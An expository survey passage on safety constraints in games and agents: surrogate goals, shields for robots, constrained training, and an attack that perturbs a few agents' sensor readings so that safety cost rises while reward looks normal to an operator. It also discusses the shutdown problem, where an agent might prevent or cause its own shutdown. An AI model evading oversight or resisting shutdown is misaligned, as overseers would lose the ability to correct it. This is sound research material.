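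An outside bettor can create gains even where payments between the players cannot. Suppose two drivers play Chicken, with payoffs of −9 each for a crash, 3 each if both swerve, and 5 and 1 if only one swerves. They agree to play a token version first, always swerve in the real game, and then use payments to give each driver the payoff from the token result. If the token result is a crash, each driver pays the bettor 12, so the bettor collects 24. Each driver still has the same reason to avoid a crash in the token game, though no real crash takes place. If each driver independently goes straight one time in six in the token game, the right to collect the 24 is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, which the bettor pays in advance and the drivers share. Only the bettor needs to assign a probability to the crash.

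When several improvements exist, principals who insist on different ones recreate the conflict they wanted to avoid. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal accept whichever improvement the other side demands, since any of them is at least as good as the default. If both principals do this, they still need to settle who proposes. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses programs that renegotiate a bad outcome after the players' original demands have clashed. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to take part, but is guaranteed only as much as it would get by fully conceding to the other's demands.

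A principal may also worry that the other side will demand more once conflict does less harm. In the desert example, a government that expects no war has less reason to choose a representative who yields. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni (2026) considers having the principal accept an improvement only if the other side's demands are the same as they would have been had the principal refused. This requires each side to verify what the other would have done in a situation that never arose. It is unclear whether AI agents could prove this to each other.

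Some safety rules could rule out these improvements by accident. DiGiovanni discusses surrogate goals, where an agent gives its successor an extra goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one. Anyone threatening the successor will then target the extra goal, so carrying out the threat doesn't harm what the first agent valued. But as a sensible precaution against misalignment, a developer might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. The AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a conflict had cut it off from every human who could approve the change.

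## Robots and vehicles that must stay within safety limits

For a robot or a car, the safety payoff is usually a physical quantity separate from the reward, such as the smallest distance to another road user during a trip. The safety aspiration level τ might then be zero or a little above. An agent can become unable to meet such a level well before any harm occurs. For example, a car doing 100 km/h towards a wall 20 metres away can no longer brake in time. The agent therefore has to avoid the situations that lead to harm as well as the harm itself.

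### Working backward from a collision

The strict approach is to find every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the others do, and to allow every action that keeps it in those states. In the invented example below, a warehouse robot shares the floor with a forklift. The robot picks an action each turn, and the forklift's move determines which of the listed states comes next.

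| State | Action | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| **Depot** | Wait | Depot |
| | Leave | Aisle |
| **Aisle** | Drive slowly | Aisle or shelf |
| | Drive fast | Shelf or blind corner |
| **Shelf** | Return | Aisle |
| | Take the shortcut | Depot or narrow gap |
| **Blind corner** | Brake | Aisle or narrow gap |
| | Turn | Depot or collision |
| **Narrow gap** | Stop | Narrow gap or collision |
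| | Squeeze past | Shelf or collision |

The calculation starts from the sixth state, the collision, and works backward:

1. Delete the collision.
2. Delete the narrow gap, because both of its actions may end in a collision.
3. Delete the blind corner. Turning may end in a collision, and braking may lead to the deleted gap.
4. Check the rest. The depot, the aisle and the shelf each have an action that cannot lead to a deleted state, so the calculation stops.

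The robot is allowed to wait at the depot or leave it, drive slowly in the aisle, and return from the shelf. It is not allowed to drive fast in the aisle, even though doing so cannot cause a collision on that turn.

A strategy is safe exactly when it uses only allowed actions. Any other action risks putting the robot in the narrow gap, where the forklift can force a collision in one turn, or in the blind corner, where it can force one in at most two. Every allowed action leads only to states that also have an allowed action, so the robot can choose freely among them and never collide.

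*Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis (Cano Córdoba, 2025), describes the general result that the largest safe set is unique, depends only on the current state, and can be computed in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. But the robot has to know its current state. If its sensors report one turn late, a robot that has just driven slowly down the aisle may still be there or may have reached the shelf, so it needs a single command that is safe in both places.

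Engineers call a program that enforces such a set a shield or a safety filter. It can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or let the agent choose and replace any unsafe choice. Cano Córdoba proves that a shield built from the largest safe set interferes as little as possible. It overrides the agent only where every other correct shield would too, and never overrides an agent that is already safe.

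The proof applies to rules about what must never happen. A rule that something must eventually happen may have no least intrusive shield. If a robot has to recharge at some point, the shield must eventually force it to, but whenever the shield does so, the robot might have recharged on its own a moment later.

### A price for violations

The backward calculation has to visit every state, and a walking robot has far too many. Many developers therefore use a softer requirement, the constrained Markov game, in which the agents seek the highest expected reward J_R while the expected total cost of violations, J_C, must not exceed a limit d. The usual training method, as Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, describe it, maximises

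J_R − λ(J_C − d),

where the multiplier λ is the price of a violation. After each round of training, the price changes to

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

so it rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. The step size η sets how fast.

Suppose a robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 but ends in a collision 30% of the time, or a slow route, which earns 6 and is safe. The limit is 0.1 collisions per run, and the step size η is 10. The robot takes the fast route when 10 − 0.3λ is more than 6, that is, when the collision penalty λ is below about 13.3. Each fast run raises λ by 2 and each slow run lowers it by 1. The penalty climbs to about 13 and then hovers there, with the robot taking the fast route in one run out of three. It averages exactly 0.1 collisions and earns 7.33 per run.

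The average meets the limit, but 30% of the fast runs still end in a collision. If training stops when λ is low, the robot is deployed with a policy that exceeds the limit threefold. Whether a policy meets an expected requirement also depends on its opponents. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy that stays within its limit in training may exceed it against an opponent it didn't train with.

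### Robots that lose at the first violation

Wu's team compared the two approaches in what they call safety-critical Markov games, where a player that violates its safety limit loses immediately. Two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a field measuring 5.2 by 3 metres, and each tries to cross the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If the two collide, the one closing in faster is considered to have caused it.

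Each robot observes 62 numbers and controls 12 joints, so it has too many possible states to list in a table. Wu and colleagues trained one neural network to keep the robot safe against an adversary that tries to make it fail, and another to score how safe each action is. Their filter allows an action that scores well enough. Otherwise it searches for the nearest acceptable action, and if it finds none, the safety network controls the robot. The robots then learned to play with this filter on.

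A theorem supports the design by showing that, if both filters are perfect, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe strategies in the original game. A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and changes no safe one. If a player could gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game, it could gain from the same switch in the filtered game, because the filter would not alter that strategy. The filtered game would then not have been in equilibrium. The theorem does not cover reckless opponents, so a robot that accepts a small risk of falling for a much better chance of scoring might beat every perfectly safe one.

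The researchers tested each method in 31,200 simulated games, in a tournament that included reckless opponents. The last two columns show the results of adding the filter to robots that had trained without it.

| Training method | Wins | Games with a violation | Wins, filter added later | Violations, filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter during training and play | 76.5% | 10.0% | | |
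| Training run ends at a violation | 56.0% | 15.8% | 51.3% | 12.4% |
| Fixed penalty in the reward | 52.8% | 24.1% | 53.5% | 10.8% |
| Cost limit, restricted updates | 37.6% | 34.7% | 40.5% | 15.7% |
| Cost limit, adjustable multiplier | 37.2% | 30.9% | 44.6% | 8.5% |

A late filter made every other method safer, but none of them won much more often. The filter kept blocking actions that their strategies produced. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, the late filter cut the second method's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. Robots that trained with the learned filter still violated safety in one game out of ten, so it is far from the perfect filter in the theorem.

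The researchers then had real robots play the attack-and-defence game against a human, with ten trials in each role. The robot with the built-in filter scored in seven attacks, with two violations, and held the human off in seven defences, with one violation. The next best method succeeded in five attacks and six defences, but ten trials per role are too few to tell whether it was really worse. One of the cost-limited robots had no violations in defence but lost all ten trials, because it moved passively across the field without contesting the human.

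### Teams that share one limit

A safety limit can also apply to a whole team. Suppose three robots push a package together and it scrapes an obstacle. If training penalizes each robot equally, all three may learn to hold back, including the two that should have kept pushing, and the team gets stuck. Zheng and colleagues instead divide the penalty according to each robot's influence on the violation. Whenever the overlap between package and obstacle reaches a new maximum, their method uses a simulator to work out how strongly each robot's action affects the violation. If the overlap grows by 6 cm and the three influences are in the ratio 4:1:1, the method assigns the robots penalties of 4, 1 and 1 cm.

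In the corridor example from an earlier section, where each robot's safety depends only on the other's speed, this rule would penalize the robot that causes the danger. But the rule measures only the size of a robot's influence, not its direction, so a robot that pulled the package away from the obstacle can receive as large a penalty as one that pushed it into the obstacle.

A run in the next table counts as a safe success if the package reaches its goal without touching anything.

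| Obstacles | Safe successes, no limit | Safe successes, best older method | Safe successes, split charge | Runs without contact, split charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 7.0% | 35.6% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 4.5% | 16.2% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 17.4% |

Splitting the penalty helped a lot with one obstacle, but with three the team still hit something in more than 80% of its runs. The method did better in a traffic simulation, where six controllers had to keep a city centre from overfilling. It completed 71% as many trips as a team that didn't have to obey the limit, while two older constrained methods completed 48% and 43% as many. It spent only 0.3% as much time above the limit as the unconstrained team. All of these tests were simulations.

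### Random exploration and the floor on team results

Two agents that share a goal can settle on a poor combination of actions that neither can improve alone. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms*, study how two agents can escape such combinations when their joint objective takes values between 0 and 1. "Safety" here means a minimum value for that objective, not the avoidance of harm. The objective must have diminishing returns, as when two agents place sensors and each extra sensor adds less than the one before.

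At each step, one randomly picked agent chooses at random among all its actions whose payoff is within β of its best payoff. The table gives the value of each combination in an example that shows the effect of β.

| | Second agent: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: A** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **B** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **C** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

With β = 0, both agents can keep choosing C forever. With β = 0.1, the first agent will at some point switch to A, since it loses only 0.01 by doing so. The second then also switches to A, and both stay there because an agent that left would lose at least 0.2. With β = 0.25, leaving becomes acceptable, and the agents move through all nine combinations of actions.

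Singh and Brown prove bounds for all such games. Any combination at which the agents settle permanently is worth more than 1/2 + β. If the agents keep moving among a set of combinations that includes the best one, the worst in that set is worth at least 1/2 − 3β/2. A larger β therefore raises the first bound and lowers the second.

When β is fixed, a lower worst value in the set containing the best combination also guarantees a higher value somewhere in any other set where the agents can get trapped. If the worst value in the first set is 1/2 − β − δ, with δ at least 0, then each of the other sets contains a combination worth more than 1/2 + β + δ. At β = 0.1, for example, a worst value of 0.4 means that each contains a combination worth more than 0.6, and a worst value of 0.35 raises that bound to 0.65. This follows from diminishing returns. If one agent can reduce the value to x by leaving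 the best combination, then the value is at least 1 − x whenever the other agent leaves alone. The proofs rely on there being only two agents, and Singh and Brown have found no simple extension to larger teams.

### Attacks on a few members of a team

Agents trained to respect a shared limit rely on each other's behaviour, which an attacker can exploit. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) slightly altered the sensor readings of a few of the six agents in a simulated robot-hand task. Their attack first looks for actions by those agents that would raise the safety cost most, even if the other agents do their best to compensate. It then changes the readings just enough that the compromised agents' own policies produce actions close to those.

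The next table shows the team's safety cost under four training methods when the attack aims directly at safety.

| Training method | No attack | One agent | Two agents | Three agents | Reward, before and with three attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 | 526 → 538 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 619 → 627 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 633 → 635 |
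| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 | 543 → 552 |

An operator who watched only the reward would think the team was doing slightly better than usual. Random noise in three agents' readings also raised the MACPO team's safety cost to 128.8, almost as much as the attack did, but it lowered the reward. The same noise left the MAPPO-Lag team's safety cost at zero.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the extra cost from a single step of the attack is at most proportional to the size of the disturbance times the square of the number of agents attacked. The costs in the table grow more slowly than this bound. The attacker also needs full access to the agents' policies and to the state of the whole team, which few outsiders would have. Zhu and colleagues suggest two defences, comparing the predicted safety cost with the observed one and training agents on disturbed readings, but tested neither. A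 shield might not help, because the same disturbed readings could mislead it.

### People who push in front of a machine that yields

People can exploit a machine that always gives way without tampering with it. In the small game worked through earlier, a known constraint helped the agent because it led the opponent to choose the reply that was better for the agent. A known habit of yielding can instead lead the opponent to choose a reply that is worse for the agent. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, model this with a large population of people who repeatedly meet autonomous vehicles. Each side either yields or pushes ahead. The table shows one of their cases, which they compare to a junction with stop signs. Each cell lists the person's reward, the machine's reward and the risk of a crash.

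| | Machine yields | Machine pushes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Person yields** | 65.5 / 65.5 / 0.078% | 17.9 / 96.8 / 0.109% |
| **Person pushes ahead** | 96.8 / 17.9 / 0.109% | −69.2 / −69.2 / 0.147% |

People in the model respond to the rewards they experience but not to the rare crashes, and they gradually adopt whichever behaviour earns more. If the machines always yield, pushing ahead earns 96.8 instead of 65.5, so in the long run everyone pushes ahead and the crash risk rises from 0.078% to 0.109% per encounter.

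The proposed remedy is to make the machines yield less often. With these rewards, when the machines yield about 74% of the time, a person does equally well by yielding or pushing ahead. The machines track how many people yield and adjust their own rate around 74% until the population settles where total reward is highest and the risk is within a chosen limit. In this example, everyone ends up yielding to machines that yield 74% of the time. The risk falls to about 0.086%, and the combined reward per encounter rises from 115 to 127.

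This improvement lowers people's average reward from 96.8 to about 53, while the machines' reward rises from 17.9 to about 74. If everyone is still pushing ahead when the machines begin to yield only 74% of the time, the risk first rises to about 0.119%. The remedy also abandons the worst-case requirement, since a machine that sometimes doesn't yield will sometimes meet a person who doesn't yield either.

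Zhang and colleagues find that yielding backfires only in some situations. In their version of a high-speed lane change, the risk of a crash is 0.057% if both vehicles yield and 0.044% if only one does, because slowing down among fast-moving traffic can itself make a crash more likely. So machines that always yield are the safest there, even after people have learned to exploit them. All of this evidence comes from simulated populations, with rewards and risks from a simulated narrow road.

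Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a similar remedy on real people. A robot that stops for every obstacle may make no progress once pedestrians learn to walk in front of it, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Their vehicle instead slowed down with a probability that rose as a pedestrian came closer but never reached 100%. The 27 participants each made 20 crossings and went first in 57% of the conflicts.

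A small threat of contact deters pedestrians only if they strongly fear contact. Suppose pushing in saves a pedestrian 2 seconds if the vehicle yields, and contact would be as bad as losing U seconds. Pushing in is then worthwhile unless the vehicle holds its course with a probability above 2/(2 + U). If U is a million, a probability of about two in a million is enough to deter the pedestrian, but if U is 3, the probability must be above 40%. The participants behaved as if U were about 3, perhaps because they were avoiding discomfort rather than injury. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and a passenger could stop it at any time. The passenger had to make three emergency stops, each for a pedestrian who admitted testing this safeguard on purpose. The experiment didn't compare this vehicle with one that always yields, so we can't tell how much effect the threat had.

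*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that drivers on public roads leave less room when they cut in front of a driverless Waymo car. The median gap was 7.6 metres, compared with 9.6 metres in front of other cars, and the difference remained at similar speeds. Drivers may be exploiting the car's caution, or they may have learned that it brakes reliably and judged the risk correctly. Either way, the data are not alarming, because gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of a Waymo (9% compared with 14%) and in 91% of the cut-ins the gap was not closing.

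Such exploitation, if it occurs, has not cancelled out the benefits of cautious driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Even so, Wilkins reports in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* that the company has experimented with making its cars "confidently assertive".

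A car can become more assertive and still meet a worst-case safety limit if it takes only actions in its largest safe set. For example, it could keep its speed until the last moment at which braking still prevents a collision. People who are unsure whether it will stop would be less likely to go first, but anyone who learns that it always brakes in time can still do so.

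## Agents that aim for a level instead of a maximum

Nearly all the agents described so far maximise something, even if only within a safe set. This is risky if the designer has left a danger out of the safety payoff, because the actions with the highest reward may be ones the designer never considered. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that aim to keep some measured total within a given range, called an aspiration, instead of maximising anything. In the project's example, an AI system that manages the climate would have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP.

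The upper end of the range matters as much as the lower end, because an agent that has to buy at least ten apples may buy ten thousand. The project distinguishes its approach from satisficing, Simon's idea of accepting whatever is good enough, because a satisficer still treats more as better.

### Hitting a target on average

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, prove that an agent can always meet such an aspiration on average if any policy can. The agent needs a correct model of its environment, and its task must end after a limited number of steps without ever returning to an earlier state. With one measure and an exact target, a simple version of the method works like this:

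1. Work backward from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest average total that each action still allows.
2. Give each available action its own target, which is the value in its range closest to the current target.
3. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current target and one whose target is at or above it.
4. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current target.
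5. Carry out the chosen action and observe the new state. If the action's target was, say, three-quarters of the way up its range, set the new target three-quarters of the way up the new state's range. Return to step 2.

Suppose a robot should give some seedlings an average of 5 litres of water a day. In the morning it has three options, and in the evening it can add 0 or 4 litres.

| Morning action | Water now | Possible average total | Target |
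|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | 0 to 4 | 4 |
| **Use the can** | 2 | 2 to 6 | 5 |
| **Use the hose** | 8 | 8 to 12 | 8 |

The robot could choose at random between using the hose and waiting. With probability (5 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 1/4, it would use the hose and add nothing in the evening. Otherwise, it would wait and add 4 litres in the evening. The total would be 8 litres a quarter of the time and 4 litres otherwise, which averages 5 litres.

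The robot could instead use the can, whose target is already 5. The evening target is then 3 litres, so the robot adds 4 litres with probability 3/4. The total is 6 litres three-quarters of the time and 2 litres otherwise, which again averages 5. If more than 7 litres would wash the seedlings away, the can is the better choice. A maximiser can make this kind of choice only when several actions tie for the best result.

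The method works because if each evening plan hits its own target on average, the right mix of morning actions hits the day's target on average. The same argument covers any number of steps. But step 5 doesn't correct for luck. Suppose the robot instead draws water from a barrel that yields 4 litres or nothing with equal probability. The average total can then be anything from 2 to 6 litres, and the target of 5 lies three-quarters of the way up that range. The evening target is 3 litres whatever the barrel yielded, so the day's total averages 7 after good luck and 3 after bad luck. Evening targets of 2 litres after good luck and 4 after bad luck would also give an overall average of 5, but the day's total would average 6 after good luck and 4 after bad luck.

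### Using the freedom for safety

Dima and colleagues extend the method to several measures at once. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The aspiration is a region in a space with one dimension for each measure. The exact set of average results the agent can reach may have a complicated shape, so the agent works inside a simpler shape. With two measures, it picks three reference policies and uses the triangle whose corners are their average results.

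At each step, the agent may choose one candidate action by any criterion. It also picks actions that can correct the average upward or downward, and gives the freely chosen action as high a probability as the aspiration allows. Preparation time grows only linearly with the number of possible transitions between states, so the safety criterion doesn't require searching through all policies.

Finding a good criterion is harder. Suppose a trader can buy or sell up to 5 crates a day and should own 12 more after six days. Buying 2 a day would avoid any large trade. A rule that makes each day's trade as small as possible buys 0, 0, 0, 2, 5 and 5 crates, because it delays buying for as long as the target stays reachable. A rule that keeps the remaining target near the middle of what is still reachable buys 5, 5, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Both cautious-sounding rules lead to two days of trading at the limit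 because they look only one step ahead.

The guarantee also covers only averages. An agent told to keep average warming at one degree could still toss a coin between a severe ice age and an equally severe heatwave. To rule this out, a designer has to add measures of the spread of outcomes or rely on the safety criterion.

SatisfIA's researchers have written software, mostly in Python and WebPPL (a language for probabilistic models), and simulate their agents in small test environments such as AI safety gridworlds. According to its website, the project has about 15 part-time volunteers and is looking for funding. *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (Heitzig, 2024) describes plans for tests with autonomous vehicles and studies of games between several agents. Games would be a serious test because the guarantee assumes an environment with fixed probabilities, and an opponent that adapts breaks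 that assumption.

### Threshold, weighted sum or strict priority

Designers who still want an agent to maximise a reward can combine it with safety in three main ways. A threshold rule maximises reward among the options that meet the required safety level τ. A weighted sum adds the safety payoff, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the reward. Strict priority selects the safest option and uses reward only to break ties. The three rules can each lead to a different choice, as a hypothetical example with three delivery plans shows.

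| Plan | Reward | Safety payoff | Sum with equal weights | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 12 | 3 | 15 | Weighted sum |
| **Steady** | 7 | 6 | 13 | Threshold, τ = 5 |
| **Slow** | 1 | 7 | 8 | Strict priority |

A weighted sum would also choose Steady if each unit of safety counted for between 1.67 and 6 units of reward. But if Fast gave a reward of 100 instead of 12, no weight would choose Steady. A weight below 24.75 would choose Fast, and a higher one would choose Slow. This is why training with an adjustable multiplier, as in the robot example earlier, can alternate between a risky policy and an overly cautious one.

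Strict priority gives up 6 units of reward here to gain 1 unit of safety, and would give up as much to gain 0.001. Its advantage is that it still selects the safest plan when none reaches τ. At τ = 8, it selects Slow, while the threshold rule excludes every plan. Designers can make strict priority less extreme by recording safety only as a pass or a fail, but that removes this advantage. If every plan fails, they all tie on safety, so the agent chooses by reward and picks Fast, the most dangerous plan.

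Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that some safety demands need strict priority. They consider the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise does its task well. Their argument runs as follows:

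1. Suppose the agent adds a fixed value for being shut down to the value of its task. If the fixed value is positive, the agent has a reason to cause a shutdown, and if it is negative, the agent has a reason to prevent one.
2. The value of shutting down must therefore depend on what the human has asked for.
3. Even then, a valuable enough task could outweigh any finite penalty for ignoring the request. To make evasion impermissible in every case, the penalty has to be infinitely larger than the value of any task.
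4. Ordinary numbers can't express this, because they have the Archimedean property: any positive amount, added to itself often enough, exceeds any other. The agent therefore needs "non-Archimedean" utilities, with obedience in a higher layer than the task.

The third step is less compelling if there is a limit to what a task can be worth. If no task is worth more than 100, a penalty of 101 would deter the agent from actions that are sure to evade a shutdown. It would not deter gambles, since an action with a 1% chance of evading a shutdown carries an expected penalty of only about 1. Strict priority deters gambles as well, but an agent that applied it to probabilities would abandon its task to reduce the chance of disobedience from one in a billion to zero. Real options are rarely exactly equally safe, so a useful agent would have to ignore very small risks, which reintroduces a threshold.

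### A game with no equilibrium

Strict priority can also leave a game without an equilibrium, even if the players can randomise. Turrini (2018), in *Endogenous games with goals*, gives an example in which each player first maximises the probability of reaching a goal and uses a secondary payoff only to break ties. Ann chooses the row and Bob the column. The secondary payoffs are 0 except where Ann gets 1.

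| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | Ann reaches her goal | Bob reaches his goal |
| **Down** | Bob reaches his goal, Ann gets 1 | Ann reaches her goal |

No combination of Ann's and Bob's strategies is stable. If Bob chooses Left more than half the time, Ann always chooses Up, and Bob then wants to switch to Right. If he chooses Left less than half the time, she always chooses Down, and he then wants to choose Left. If he chooses each half the time, Ann's two actions are equally likely to reach her goal, so she breaks the tie with the secondary payoff and chooses Down, and Bob again wants to choose Left.

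Any finite value for the goal restores the equilibrium. If reaching a goal is worth 1,000 to each player, Ann mixes equally and Bob chooses Left about 50.03% of the time, which is just enough to offset her extra 1. Turrini's main model uses finite bonuses to keep goals ahead of other payoffs. The missing equilibrium therefore matters more for the theory than for the players, who could come very close to an equilibrium. Turrini also proves that, even under strict priority, deleting strictly dominated strategies never changes the set of equilibria, and that if only one combination of strategies is left, it is the unique equilibrium.

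### What "rational" means without maximising

Readers of Heitzig's agenda objected that an agent must act as if it maximised some utility function if it never makes a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Heitzig replied that any deterministic program maximises some function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else. He thinks safety depends on whether the agent chose its behaviour by searching for a maximum. Another reader argued that a competent agent with the wrong goals is dangerous whether or not it maximises. Heitzig agreed that giving up maximisation is not sufficient for safety, but considers it necessary.

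*Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2026) gives each player i a whole number k_i. In a satisficing equilibrium, each player i chooses one of their k_i best replies to the other players' actions. If every k_i is 1, this is a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises.

In one example, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The game has no equilibrium in which each player sticks to a single action, because each wants to undercut the other by one. If both players are satisfied with a best or second-best reply, there are three equilibria: both ask for 20, or either one asks for 20 and the other for 19. People in experiments also tended to ask for high amounts.

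Such equilibria are common. Only about 63% of games have a Nash equilibrium in single actions, but if one player accepts a second-best reply and the rest play best replies, the share of games without an equilibrium shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. Players need to know each other's actions, but not each other's preferences. At least one game with three players and three actions each has no such equilibrium, because in every combination of actions some player is making their worst possible reply.

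In the small game from earlier, the agent fits this definition at τ = 4, where it plays Middle, its second-best reply to L by reward. At τ = 5 it plays Cautious, the worst of its three replies, so k would have to be 3, which allows all of them. Ranks also don't reflect the size of payoffs. An agent with k = 2 may choose its second-best action whether that action gives slightly less reward than the best one or causes a disaster, so k can't replace a safety level.

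A more general theory lets each player follow any choice rule. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, describe a player by a selection function. Its input is the player's whole situation p, which assigns an outcome to each available action, and its output is the set of actions the player would accept. Maximising is one such function, and taking the second-best option is another. If p assigns each action a reward r(x) and a safety payoff s(x), the threshold rule is

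ε(p) = { x : s(x) ≥ τ, and r(x) ≥ r(y) for every y with s(y) ≥ τ }.

*Higher-Order Game Theory* (2015) builds games from such rules. A game consists of a selection function for each player and an outcome function for the rules of play. Because the players are defined separately from their situation, a designer could replace a threshold agent with a maximiser without changing the rest of the model. In a selection equilibrium, each player's action is one their rule allows, given what the others do. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (2014) proves that this is the same as a Nash equilibrium if everyone maximises a payoff. If everyone follows the threshold rule, it is the constrained Nash equilibrium defined earlier.

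*A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (2013) extends Nash's existence theorem to finite games of this type. The extension can't cover every rule that players might apply to their randomised strategies, because Turrini's game has no equilibrium. Any rule counts as rational under the general theory, so the theory is better for comparing designs than for predicting play.

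### Gambling near a survival threshold

A threshold can change an agent's attitude to risk even if its designer only asked it to maximise reward. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that have to stop when a resource runs out. The agent starts with a budget b, and each reward R raises or lowers it. If the budget reaches zero, the agent earns nothing more. It also can't lose more than it has, so in its calculations a reward counts as

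max(−b, R).

This creates two opposing incentives. The agent benefits from surviving because it can then earn future rewards, but it ignores any part of a loss that exceeds its budget.

In the paper's example, an AI assistant talks to a user, and the budget represents the user's patience. A satisfied user adds 10 to it, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The last column shows each action's value to the assistant if the budget is 10 and only one round is left.

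| Action | Possible results | Average reward | Value to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask for more detail** | Always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| **Moderate answer** | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| **Extreme answer** | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the extreme answer. It loses only its remaining 10 in either kind of failure, so it prefers the answer that fails less often, even though that answer's failure is five times as bad for the user.

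With many rounds left, the same assistant becomes cautious at low budgets. Asking for detail is the only action that never ends the conversation, and eleven questions would raise the budget from 10 to 21, enough to survive one dissatisfied reply. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove conditions for each attitude:

- **Low budget, little time left:** the agent seeks risk, because it has little to lose.
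- **Low budget, much time left:** the agent avoids risk, because stopping would cost it many future rewards.
- **High enough budget:** the agent simply chooses the action with the highest average reward. The budget it needs for this falls as the end approaches.

The risk-seeking case matters most for safety, because someone else may have to bear the rest of the loss. If a trading program bankrupts a firm, the owner still has the debts after the program stops. Raising the penalty for the worst outcome doesn't help, because an assistant with a budget of 10 responds to a penalty of 1,000 just as it would to one of 100.

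Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding a safe alternative instead. In the last round of the example, the designer would have to raise the reward for a neutral result from 1 to more than 9. This method is sure to work only if some action avoids every outcome the harmful action can produce, and often none does. They also suggest making the agent plan further ahead so that it values survival more. In their calculations, the assistant stops taking the risky action at low budgets only once its horizon reaches a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

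These remedies assume that the agent never counts losses beyond its budget. A designer who can write the agent's objective directly could include the full loss, and the moderate answer would then be better in the last round, 7 to 4.5. The model also assumes a single resource, known probabilities and an agent that plans perfectly, so the exact switching points will not apply to real systems. But the same incentive can arise whenever a safety rule ends a run at the first violation, as one training method for four-legged robots did. Near the end of a run, a robot has little future reward left to lose, so the rule deters it least.

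## Language models that answer and play under safety requirements

A company that builds a product on someone else's language model usually can't retrain the model or see how it works inside, but it can still impose a safety level from outside. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, do this with a program that selects which of the model's several candidate replies the user gets.

### Choosing a reply within a risk budget

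One candidate is always a safe fallback, such as a refusal. For every candidate i, the program estimates M_i, how much more helpful it is than the fallback, and Δ_i, how much riskier it is. It then picks the probabilities π_i that

maximise Σ π_i · M_i, subject to Σ π_i · Δ_i ≤ T,

where T is the risk budget. Helpfulness is the reward here, −Δ is the safety payoff, and the safety aspiration level τ is −T. The limit is an expected requirement. The fallback scores 0 on both measures, so the safe set is never empty as long as T is at least 0.

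Suppose a user asks how to create a strong chemical reaction at home, and the candidates have these invented scores:

| Reply | Extra helpfulness | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | 0 | 0 |
| **Suggest baking soda and vinegar** | 2 | 0.2 |
| **Suggest a mixture that gives off toxic gas** | 3 | 1 |

With a budget of 0.1, the program suggests baking soda half the time and refuses otherwise. With a budget of 0.4, it suggests baking soda 75% of the time and the toxic mixture 25% of the time, for an average helpfulness of 2.25. A simple filter that removed every reply with an extra risk above 0.4 would always suggest baking soda, for a helpfulness of 2, so the program's extra 0.25 comes from giving a quarter of its users a dangerous answer.

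A service that always gives the most probable reply, as Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest for avoiding randomness, can exceed the risk budget. At T = 0.7, the toxic mixture has a probability of 62.5%, so the service would always suggest it, with an extra risk of 1.

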